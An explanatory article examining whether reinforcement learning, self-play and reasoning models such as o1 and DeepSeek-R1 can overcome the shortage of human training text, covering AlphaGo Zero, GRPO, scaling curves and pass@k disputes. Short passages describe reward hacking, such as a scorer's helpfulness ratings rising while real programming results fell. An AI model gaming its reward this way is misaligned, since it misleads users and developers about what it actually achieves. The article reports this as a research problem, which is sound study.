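# Reinforcement learning, self-play and reasoning models as an answer to the shortage of human text

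## The shortage of human text and the example of Go

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, get most of their knowledge from text that people wrote. That text is finite, and researchers have been asking for several years what will happen when developers have used nearly all of it. One common answer is that models can keep improving through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks, a machine checks the attempts, and further training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The best-known success of this method is AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind presented in 2017 and that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. Whether language models can improve in the same way depends on how closely language resembles Go.

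### Why pretraining needs ever more text

Pretraining is the first stage in making a language model. Developers collect a very large body of mostly human text and split it into tokens, pieces that average about 0.8 of an English word. At each point in the text, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the token that came next more probable. The result is a base model. The text needs no hand labelling, so the only limits are computing power and the amount of text.

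Scaling laws that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022 imply that, for a given amount of computation, a model does best with about 20 tokens of training text for each parameter. As a rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. If D is the number of tokens, the model should have D/20 parameters, and training takes about 6 × D × D/20, or 0.3D², operations. A developer who uses a hundred times more computation therefore wants ten times more text.

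*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This is the most cited estimate, and it comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. The paper projects that models will have used all of this text sometime between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval).

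To reach their estimate, Villalobos and colleagues multiplied the number of pages in Google's index, about 250 billion, by the plain text on an average page, about 7,000 bytes, and converted the result to tokens at roughly four bytes each. After they accounted for the uncertainty in each figure, the median was 510 trillion tokens. They then kept only the 10–40% that they thought good enough to train on, and scaled this up by as much as five times because a model can usefully be trained on the same text more than once. The largest training sets in 2024 held around 10 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate would give some 330 trillion tokens, which fits their median date of 2028.

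The same group has revised this forecast before, which is a reason to treat it with caution. In 2022 it predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. It moved the date after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages can beat curated collections, and that repetition does little harm. The date also depends on how much text developers use to train a model of a given size. They often train small models on more text than the scaling laws recommend, because small models are cheaper to run. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that the stock would last until 2027 if developers exceeded the recommended ratio by a factor of five, but only until 2025 at a factor of a hundred. They left out private messages, images and video. The 2024 figures still appear to be Epoch AI's most recent.

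The data wall is the point at which developers have used nearly all the useful human text. The name overstates the limit, because developers can still enlarge the model without adding text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this could deliver the equivalent of up to a hundredfold more computation before the gains flattened out. The slowdown may have begun already. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says that limited text is "already somewhat reducing" the returns to larger pretraining runs, and that progress in 2025 kept its pace because new techniques such as reinforcement learning made up the difference. This is an informed opinion offered in passing, without measurements to support it, but it is consistent with the forecast.

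### The argument in four premises

In reinforcement learning, a model makes attempts, receives a score for each, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. The score can come from a person or from a verifier, a program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. A verifier can be an answer key for a mathematics problem, a set of tests for software, or a proof checker for a formal proof. An environment consists of a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and the verifier that scores it. In self-play, a system produces its own practice by playing against itself or setting itself tasks.

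With these terms, the case that AI can get past the data wall comes down to four premises:

1. Human text can no longer supply much further improvement.
2. Where a machine can check answers, a model's own attempts can serve as training data.
3. That supply grows with computation, and it can take a model beyond what its text taught it.
4. The gains reach tasks that no machine can check.

Someone could accept the first three and reject the last. AI systems would then keep getting better at mathematics and programming, while their legal advice, teaching and historical judgement would stay roughly at the level reached by training on human text.

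Interest in self-play predates the worry about a shortage of text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and for years its chief scientist, gave a talk on it at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2017. A forum post, *An observation on self-play*, recounts his speculation that agents might develop general abilities by competing with one another, as early humans perhaps did. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Sutskever said self-play had appealed to him because it offered a way to create models "using compute only, without data". By then he was less enthusiastic about its original form, which he called "too narrow", good for negotiation and strategy and little else.

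Sutskever's best-known statement of the first premise came in December 2024, again at NeurIPS. In *AI with reasoning power will be less predictable, Ilya Sutskever says*, Dastin (2024) reported for Reuters that he predicted pretraining as we know it "will unquestionably end", because computing power grows and data does not. "We have but one internet," he said. Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist* includes the phrases that became well known, "peak data" and data as "the fossil fuel of AI". The ways forward he mentioned included data that AI generates itself and models that weigh several answers before choosing one.

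The fullest statement of this argument is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a 2025 essay by David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. They argue that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge to be had from human data is "rapidly approaching a limit". They add that even an endless web would not contain theorems or technologies that nobody has discovered yet. On the third premise, they argue that new data must get better as the system gets stronger, and that any fixed procedure for generating synthetic data will soon fall behind the system it is meant to teach. A model's own attempts meet this condition because they improve as the model does.

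On the fourth premise, Silver and Sutton rely less than most people who make this argument on skill spreading from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones, and more on expanding what counts as checkable. They point out that many outcomes in the world can be measured, such as heart rates, exam results, sales and carbon dioxide levels. If a user asked for help with fitness, for example, a neural network would turn the request into a score based on sleep, steps and pulse, and the user's satisfaction would correct that score over time.

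The proposal is attractive, but its signals are less reliable than a proof checker's verdict or the result of a Go game. A system could raise a user's step count without making the user fitter. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Silver and Sutton expect user feedback to catch many such errors but concede that nothing guarantees it. They also note that real-world outcomes, such as drug trial results, take time to arrive, which was not a problem in Go.

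### How AlphaGo Zero learned

Earlier versions of AlphaGo first imitated human experts and then improved through self-play. AlphaGo Zero skipped the imitation. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues started with a network with random parameters, so its first games were nonsense, and ran the following cycle.

1. **The network proposes.** Given a board position s, the network produces two things: a probability for each possible move, p, and an estimate v of how likely the player to move is to win.
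2. **Search improves on the proposal.** Before each move the program runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds in all. Each simulation follows a line of play into the future, favouring moves that have turned out well so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. At the end of the line the network evaluates the new position, and the program passes that value back up to the moves that led there. The more often the search has visited a move, the higher the probability it receives in a new list, π. These probabilities usually pick out much stronger moves than p does.
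3. **The game produces a result.** The program plays both sides in this manner until the game ends, and the rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1.
4. **The network learns from both.** Training changes the network so that p moves closer to π and v closer to z. In symbols, it minimises (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large.

Then the cycle starts again with the new network. A stronger network makes the search stronger, which gives the next network better moves to copy. As a safeguard, the researchers let a new network generate training games only after it had beaten the current best network in more than 55% of 400 test games.

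The first run lasted three days and produced 4.9 million games of self-play. After 36 hours, the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and after 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and produced 29 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11.

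Silver and colleagues also measured how much of this strength came from the network and how much from the search. They used the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. With search, AlphaGo Zero rated 5,185. The same network without search, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, rated 3,055, slightly below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Searching during play therefore added more than 2,000 points. The equivalent in language models is inference-time compute, the computation a model uses while it answers. AlphaGo Zero also used search in training, where the network learned from the moves that the search chose.

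The researchers also trained an identical network to predict the moves in a large collection of human games. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves. But the self-taught player was beating it within the first 24 hours of training, which showed that imitating people well is a different skill from playing well.

### What Go has and most language tasks lack

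Silver and colleagues listed what they had built in, because anyone applying the method to another game would have to replace it. The program had perfect knowledge of the rules. It used them to work out exactly which position would follow from any sequence of moves, so it could try a line of play thousands of times at no risk and with very little computation. Every game ended within 722 moves and had a winner. Under the scoring rules that people use, the result is not well defined if play stops before the borders of the territories are settled, so the researchers trained the program with a different scoring rule that a program can always apply.

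Self-play also gave AlphaGo Zero an opponent that always matched its own strength. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, describe the program as learning from "the strongest player in the world: AlphaGo itself". A player who faces only much stronger or much weaker opponents loses or wins every game and learns little.

Few of the things people ask of language models have all four properties.

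| Task | Exact rules | Cheap, perfect simulation | Unambiguous result | Evenly matched opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Programming with tests | Yes | Often | Partly: tests can miss faults | No |
| Mathematics with an answer key | For the answer only | Not needed | For the answer, not the reasoning | No |
| Legal advice, essays, research plans | No | No | No | No |

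Formal proof comes closest to Go, and programming is not far behind, which helps explain why reinforcement learning on language models took hold in mathematics and code. The last column matters too, because a list of mathematics problems does not get harder as the model improves. The model learns nothing from problems it always solves or never solves, so someone has to keep finding new ones at the edge of its ability. In Go, self-play provided the right level of difficulty automatically.

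AlphaGo Zero also learned more from each attempt than language models usually do, because its search gave the network a better target at every move. Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that, in current practice, a model may take thousands of steps before it offers a solution, and the grade for that solution is then used to train every step, good or bad. Until it offers a solution, the model learns nothing. He expected developers to add running estimates of whether an attempt is going well, like v in Go, and thought this would make training faster without making anything new possible.

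Silver and Sutton acknowledge that reinforcement learning agents mastered backgammon, chess, poker and StarCraft but never moved from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended problems with many vague ones. Human text enabled language models to handle open-ended problems, but in their view the models lost the ability to discover things for themselves.

Forethought distinguishes between a trained network and the algorithm that trains it. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the learning algorithm that masters chess can also master Go, as AlphaGo Zero's successor AlphaZero showed. Go is therefore good evidence that the method works wherever its conditions hold, but it is no evidence for the fourth premise, which needs one trained network to get better at tasks it did not practise.

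### Starting from nothing, or starting from text

People in this debate draw two different lessons from AlphaGo Zero. The strong reading is that a system should learn entirely from its own experience, without human data, as AlphaGo Zero did. The weak reading is that developers should add reinforcement learning to a model that has already learned from text.

Silver has committed his career to something close to the strong reading. He left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which, according to *Era of Experience* (2026), reportedly raised a seed round of around one billion dollars, the largest ever for a European startup. Physics World describes a talk in which he used a video of a baby picking up toys and putting them down to illustrate how a system might learn. Sutton, who has his own lab, Oak Lab, made a similar case at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026. As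 金 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *强化学习之父：静态数据模式已达天花板，下一代AI路线靠经验*, Sutton said that many high-quality data sources are used up, and that language models cannot judge whether their own behaviour is good because they have no goals and no reward. That criticism applies to pretraining, but it is weaker against models later trained with reinforcement learning, since they do receive a reward.

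The deeper reason for the strong reading is that human data may contain human mistakes. Silver and Sutton imagine a system trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem by spirits. People got past such ideas by testing them against the world, which a system that only imitates people cannot do. Silver and Sutton also doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for thought. Go offers some support, since AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals play and then came to prefer variations nobody had known.

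But Go also provides a good argument for the weak reading. AlphaGo Master used the same learning algorithm and the same kind of network as AlphaGo Zero, except that it began by imitating human games and used some hand-designed features. It beat top professionals 60–0, so starting from human games clearly did not limit it to human level. AlphaGo Zero later beat Master 89–11. The human start may have made Master weaker in the end, but the hand-designed features could equally explain the loss.

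The practical case for starting from text is stronger still. Two players who move at random will still finish a game of Go, and one of them will win, so a system can learn from the very first game. But a language model that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing one particular 20-token answer. The verifier would score every attempt zero, so training would have nothing to reinforce. Pretraining solves this by giving the model a reasonable chance of success before reinforcement learning begins. It also gives the model a breadth that game-playing systems never had, including the ability to understand what a user is asking for.

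Silver and Sutton's essay leaves more room for human data than the strong reading does. One of their main examples, DeepMind's theorem-proving system AlphaProof, began with around a hundred thousand human proofs before generating a hundred million of its own, and they write of reconciling self-discovery with the generality that human data brought. The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, also started from human text. The data wall remains for such systems, because human text still determines which problems a model can solve often enough to begin learning from its own attempts.

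## How reasoning models learn from checked answers

The second premise is that a model's own attempts can serve as training data wherever a machine can check the answers. The first prominent evidence came in September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of its o1 model. Before answering a question, o1 writes a chain of thought, the steps that lead to its answer. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to make this chain of thought more productive, and researchers now call models trained this way reasoning models.

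### What OpenAI revealed about o1

The best-known results in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. Each of its 15 problems has a whole-number answer, so a program can check the answers. On the 2024 contest, OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while its reasoning model o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts.

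OpenAI also published two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME. In one, accuracy rose as OpenAI gave the model more reinforcement learning. In the other, it rose as the model used more inference-time compute on each problem. Both charts show compute on a logarithmic scale, and each doubling added roughly the same number of points. A developer short of text could apparently raise accuracy by using more compute in either training or inference.

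OpenAI called o1's training "highly data-efficient" and wrote that the constraints on scaling it "differ substantially" from those on pretraining. It did not publish the algorithm or the number of practice problems, and it showed users only a summary of the raw chains of thought. Nobody outside the company could test these claims, or tell whether o1 ran an explicit search like AlphaGo Zero's or wrote one long chain of thought.

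### One question, sixteen attempts

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a working method for training reasoning models in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which describes two models. R1, the finished product, was trained with a mix of methods. R1-Zero shows the mechanism more clearly, because the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first giving that model worked solutions to imitate.

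Each training step used 32 questions. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, which differed because it picked every token at random, weighted by the probabilities it had assigned. A program scored the attempts by fixed rules, with an answer key for mathematics and tests for code. It also checked that the reasoning and the answer were in the required places, but it did not evaluate the reasoning itself.

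DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), converts the scores into "advantages". If rᵢ is the score of attempt i, and the group consists of the 16 attempts at the same question, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

Training makes the tokens of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the other 12 score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58.

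| Right attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each right attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore changes the model more than a routine one. When all the attempts are right, or all are wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. To keep updates modest, the algorithm limits how far one update can shift a token's probability and applies a small penalty when the model drifts from a recent copy of itself.

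GRPO has no counterpart to v, the network's running estimate of who is winning in Go. An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, trains a second network to make such estimates, and that network is usually about as large as the model. Guo and colleagues argue that the estimates are hard to learn for long chains of thought, because the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which requires no second network. The drawback, as Sutskever described, is that good and bad steps get the same credit.

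To attempt the same question sixteen times, a model also needs a task it can restart from the same point. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that this matters as much as checkability. A thousand copies of a model can work on identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would block them if they all practised on its checkout page, even though a program could easily check whether an order went through. Patel thinks this helps explain why models have been slower to learn to use a computer than to write code. The need to restart narrows the second premise, because some tasks with clear outcomes, such as court cases, cannot be run again.

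DeepSeek's researchers scored the reasoning tasks with fixed rules instead of a neural network because they had seen neural scoring lead to reward hacking. When they used a neural network to score helpfulness, its scores kept rising while the model's results on programming contests fell.

### What changed in R1-Zero

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with a single attempt per problem, and to 86.7% with a majority vote over multiple attempts. On the hardest of five levels in MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy rose from around 55% to 90%. The model could solve most of the easier problems early in training, so the later gains came mainly from the harder ones.

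The attempts also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no rule rewarded length. Guo and colleagues counted words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was almost absent early on and became common only after step 8,000. They call this the model's "self-evolution", which is basically right, since nobody had written the model examples of how to check its work.

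But checked answers don't explain all of R1-Zero's performance. At step 8,200 the researchers doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens, and they report that accuracy and length both jumped at that point. The base model had also been trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so its training data already contained plenty of worked reasoning. There is a separate dispute about how much of R1-Zero's ability was already present in the base model.

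The model may also have seen the test, because its base model was trained on text from as late as July 2024, months after that year's AIME. DeepSeek removed passages that shared a ten-word sequence with a test question, but this method misses paraphrases. R1-Zero's score of 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese National High School Mathematics Olympiad is better evidence, because that contest came after the cut-off and memorised answers cannot explain the score.

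### How many questions it took

The run took 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Guo and colleagues report that it made 1.6 passes through the training questions, which implies about 208,000 different questions. Their supplement lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. Another 8,000 bug-fixing problems, mentioned separately, might bring the total to 88,000. With either total, the run would have made about four passes, so one of the published figures must be wrong or describe a different set.

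Either number is tiny beside the 14.8 trillion tokens of DeepSeek's pretraining text. Based on the average lengths in the supplement, the mathematics, science and logic questions total about 13 million tokens, less than a millionth of the pretraining text. The model generated the rest of its practice material itself, some 27 billion tokens if its attempts averaged 5,000 tokens each.

The run was also cheap, taking about 101,000 GPU-hours, which DeepSeek valued at $202,000. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts that GPU time at 3.75% of the computation used for pretraining.

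This strongly supports the second premise for mathematics and programming. But people still wrote most of the questions and reference answers, which came from sources such as examinations, contests and bug reports. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no reliable way to mark them. Reinforcement learning let developers get more training from each human-written question, since the model can practise on it until it always succeeds.

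### Turning longer thinking into training data

The two curves in OpenAI's announcement are connected, because inference-time compute can also produce training data. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 64 independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.95⁶⁴, or about 96%. A verifier can pick out a correct attempt, and training on it makes the model more likely to solve the problem in one try. AlphaGo Zero's search similarly produced training data for its network in Go.

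GRPO does this a little at every step. DeepSeek also did it on a larger scale when it made R1. After a first round of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek had the model answer each question several times and kept only the correct, readable answers. This produced about 600,000 examples, with around four billion tokens of reasoning, judging by the average lengths in the supplement. DeepSeek then trained the original base model on these and 200,000 examples of other kinds of work. It used the same material to train smaller models, which learned to reason by imitating it.

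Some questions in the collection had answers that fixed rules could not grade. For these, another DeepSeek model compared the answer with a reference solution. This extends the method beyond strict verifiers, but the model being trained may learn mistakes that the judging model wrongly accepts.

An OpenAI experiment shows the value of checking answers. OpenAI tested a model based on o1 under the conditions of the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest that allowed 50 submissions per problem. The model wrote many candidate programs for each problem. When OpenAI chose 50 of them at random, the model scored 156 points on average. Choosing them using tests and a learned scoring function raised the score to 213. When OpenAI allowed 10,000 submissions per problem, without any selection, the score was 362, above the gold medal threshold. The model could evidently write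 much better programs than it could identify. With a reliable verifier, developers can find those programs and train the model on them.

### The cost of learning from one score

The main objection to this approach is that reinforcement learning wastes computation. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, quantified this objection in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025). He measures information in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

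Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits. By late in pretraining the model can predict most of what comes next, so Ord estimates that each token provides only about 3 bits of new information. A pass-or-fail score provides at most one bit, which it reaches only when the model succeeds half the time. With 4 successes in 16, each score provides about 0.8 bits. At the time of o1, an attempt might use more than 10,000 tokens, so the score provided less than 0.0001 bits per token. Ord guesses that an AI agent uses a million tokens per attempt at a long software task. He concludes that an hour of reinforcement learning gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information to learn from than an hour of pretraining.

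*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes a second drawback of reinforcement learning. The model has to write its attempts token by token, which uses the hardware much less efficiently than processing existing text, as in pretraining.

R1-Zero's figures fit Ord's estimate. Its 5.3 million right-or-wrong verdicts contain at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, DeepSeek's pretraining text provided about 44 trillion bits. Per GPU-hour, reinforcement learning supplied roughly 300,000 times less information than pretraining. Yet training on those verdicts raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%. Ord's estimate may well be right, but the number of bits is clearly a poor guide to how much a model improves.

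One explanation, which Ord himself offers, is that some bits are far more useful than others. Much of what a model learns in pretraining is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, whereas whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task. Ord also notes that scores for partial success could provide more information, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. His best guess is that reinforcement learning gives models great depth in the skills that developers choose to train, but less breadth.

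Patel sees an advantage in the small amount of information. He thinks reinforcement learning changes only what the model needs to get the result right, so it overwrites less of what the model already knows. The evidence mildly supports this. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two models on mathematics, once by reinforcement learning and once by imitation of worked solutions. Imitation damaged their other skills more widely, but reinforcement learning also made them worse at some tasks.

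Developers can also try to get more feedback from each attempt. Patel describes on-policy self-distillation, in which a model that has gained experience during a long session teaches a copy without that experience. The copy attempts a task, and training compares the two models' predictions at every token. This gives much more feedback than one score at the end and needs no verifier, but it works only if the teacher learned the right things during its session.

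### How results scale with more training

R1-Zero's cost is a poor guide to how much the next tenfold increase in reinforcement learning will improve a model. In a second paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord tried to estimate this from OpenAI's charts. A hundredfold increase in inference-time compute raised o1's AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference-time compute would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Data for o3, o1's successor, looked similar, with its score rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in training.

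Such increases were affordable because reinforcement learning started as a tiny part of the cost of training. If it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, ten times more of it adds only 10%. By July 2025, xAI's chart for its Grok 4 model suggested that reinforcement learning had used about as much computation as pretraining. From that level, another tenfold increase would multiply the total by 5.5. In November 2025, Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps before the cheap gains ended. He also stressed that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from letting models use longer chains of thought, which raise the cost of every use.

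Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that last point but disputes how long the burden will last. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. By December a newer model needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates, very roughly, that the cost of a given level of ability generally falls five- to tenfold each year, partly because developers train cheaper models on the reasoning of expensive ones.

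Epoch AI also considers the 10,000-fold figure weak because it depends on slopes read from a few points on charts with no numbers on the computation axis. Ord found a version with relative numbers, which partly answers this objection. The more serious problem is that the charts describe OpenAI's early methods, and better algorithms can make the curve steeper. The shortage of bits also does not explain the shallow slope. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining, its curve on a logarithmic scale would be further to the right but just as steep.

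Khatri and colleagues measured the curve directly, in experiments that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that accuracy R follows an S-shaped curve as computation C grows:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ).

R₀ is the starting accuracy, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation needed to reach half the possible gain, and B determines how steep the climb is. With B at 2, close to the value for the paper's best recipe, a run makes 80% of its total gain by twice C_mid and 99% by ten times C_mid, after which further training adds almost nothing. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run correctly predicted the results up to 100,000.

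The ceiling applies to one model, one recipe and one set of questions, and changing any of them can move it. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the final level. Dropping questions once the model answered them correctly in at least 90% of its attempts also raised the final level, as one would expect from the GRPO table. A larger model outperformed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning.

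In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested this kind of forecast on a wider range of tasks. They fitted both an S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The two formulas were almost indistinguishable over the first 200 steps. After that, the run that practised only mathematics kept improving along the straight line, while the run that also practised programming followed the S-curve and levelled off. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning. Researchers therefore cannot tell from early training whether a ceiling is near, and no laboratory has published curves that would show whether the largest models are approaching one.

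*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), by Jingyan Shen and colleagues, compared base models by how well they predicted text they had not seen. Models that predicted it better consistently reached higher accuracy after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and the relationship became more regular as that amount grew. If a shortage of text slows the improvement of base models, it will probably also reduce the gains from reinforcement learning.

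## Whether training adds new abilities, and where new tasks come from

The third premise is that practice can take a model beyond what it learned from text. Higher scores alone don't prove this, because a model that used to solve a problem once in fifty attempts and now solves it nearly every time could already find the solution. If reinforcement learning only makes models more reliable, the base model still limits what the trained model can do. The premise also depends on being able to produce more practice tasks with more computation, but people have written most of the tasks so far.

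### What a model can solve in many attempts

To study whether training adds new abilities, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. It measures reliability when k is 1 and gives a rough idea of which problems the model can solve at all when k is in the hundreds.

Training can raise a model's success rate with one attempt per problem but lower its success rate with many. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 2% of attempts and problem B in 1%, and after training it solves A in 80% and B in none. With one attempt at each problem, the trained model averages 40% and the base model 1.5%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model has a 99.4% chance of solving A and a 92.4% chance of solving B, an average of about 96%, while the trained model averages 50% because it never solves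 B. The base model has the higher average from 48 attempts onward.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt per question, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training questions solved in a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

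With so many attempts, a model could get some answers right by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning. For the AIME problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its attempts, they found at least one sound solution to five of the six problems they could judge. The base model also assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's solutions, though this test covered only two problems. By contrast, a model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model at every k, presumably because it had learned new methods from them.

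Yue and colleagues concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. R1-Zero fits this view, since its base model had already seen plenty of worked reasoning. Even if they are right, there is much room for improvement, because with each of the six algorithms they tried, the trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

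### Whether the curves really cross

Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a small experiment in which pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%, and calls the answer "decisive", but the difference is one problem in 30. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, tested nine public models, including four that Yue and colleagues had used. The curves appeared to cross for six of the nine, but no crossing remained statistically significant once Yang allowed for the number of models tested. Some of the crossings may still be real, because a test of this size would often miss a loss of one or two points.

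The limit on answer length also distorts the comparison. Base models tend to write longer answers, and unfinished answers count as wrong. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, one base model ran out of space in 31% of attempts, compared with 12% for its trained version.

Yang therefore ran a cleaner test, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens and 1,060 problems that did not overlap with one model's training set. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model when allowed many attempts per problem, but two with 7 billion did not. One of the smaller models was ProRL, whose developers had argued in 2025 that reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve if training continues for long enough. ProRL gained 11.4 points with one attempt but, despite its longer training, had a small loss of 2.1 points with 128.

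Yang also found where such losses come from. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts, while ProRL solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. Across the models that fell behind, the loss came from the 2–3% of solvable problems on which training had made the model settle on a single wrong answer. Even when Yang supplied up to 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to those problems, the model usually failed to finish it. On average, though, hard problems became easier. This settles part of the dispute, because it shows that reinforcement learning can leave a model unable to solve a few problems, but that gains on easy problems don't generally come with losses on hard ones.

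### Problems the base model never solved

A model can also learn to solve new problems while the total number it can solve falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked the problems that a 7-billion-parameter base model had failed in all 256 attempts. The model became able to solve some of them during ordinary reinforcement learning, mostly early on, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

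They blame continued training on questions the model can already answer. If a model gets one of eight attempts right, it will almost certainly succeed within 256, so more practice on that question cannot raise pass@256. The extra practice can still narrow the range of solutions the model tries. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training questions, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

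Chen and colleagues trained a model only on questions where all eight attempts had failed. A model trained with GRPO would learn nothing from such questions. Their method gave every wrong attempt a score of −1, which made the wrong answers less likely and shifted probability to other answers. After this training, pass@256 was higher than the base model's on the difficult tests.

Still, 256 failures don't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds once in 500 attempts on average has about a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution. Whether an ability is new is therefore a matter of degree, and a model that training takes from one success in a million attempts to one in two has, in practice, gained a new ability.

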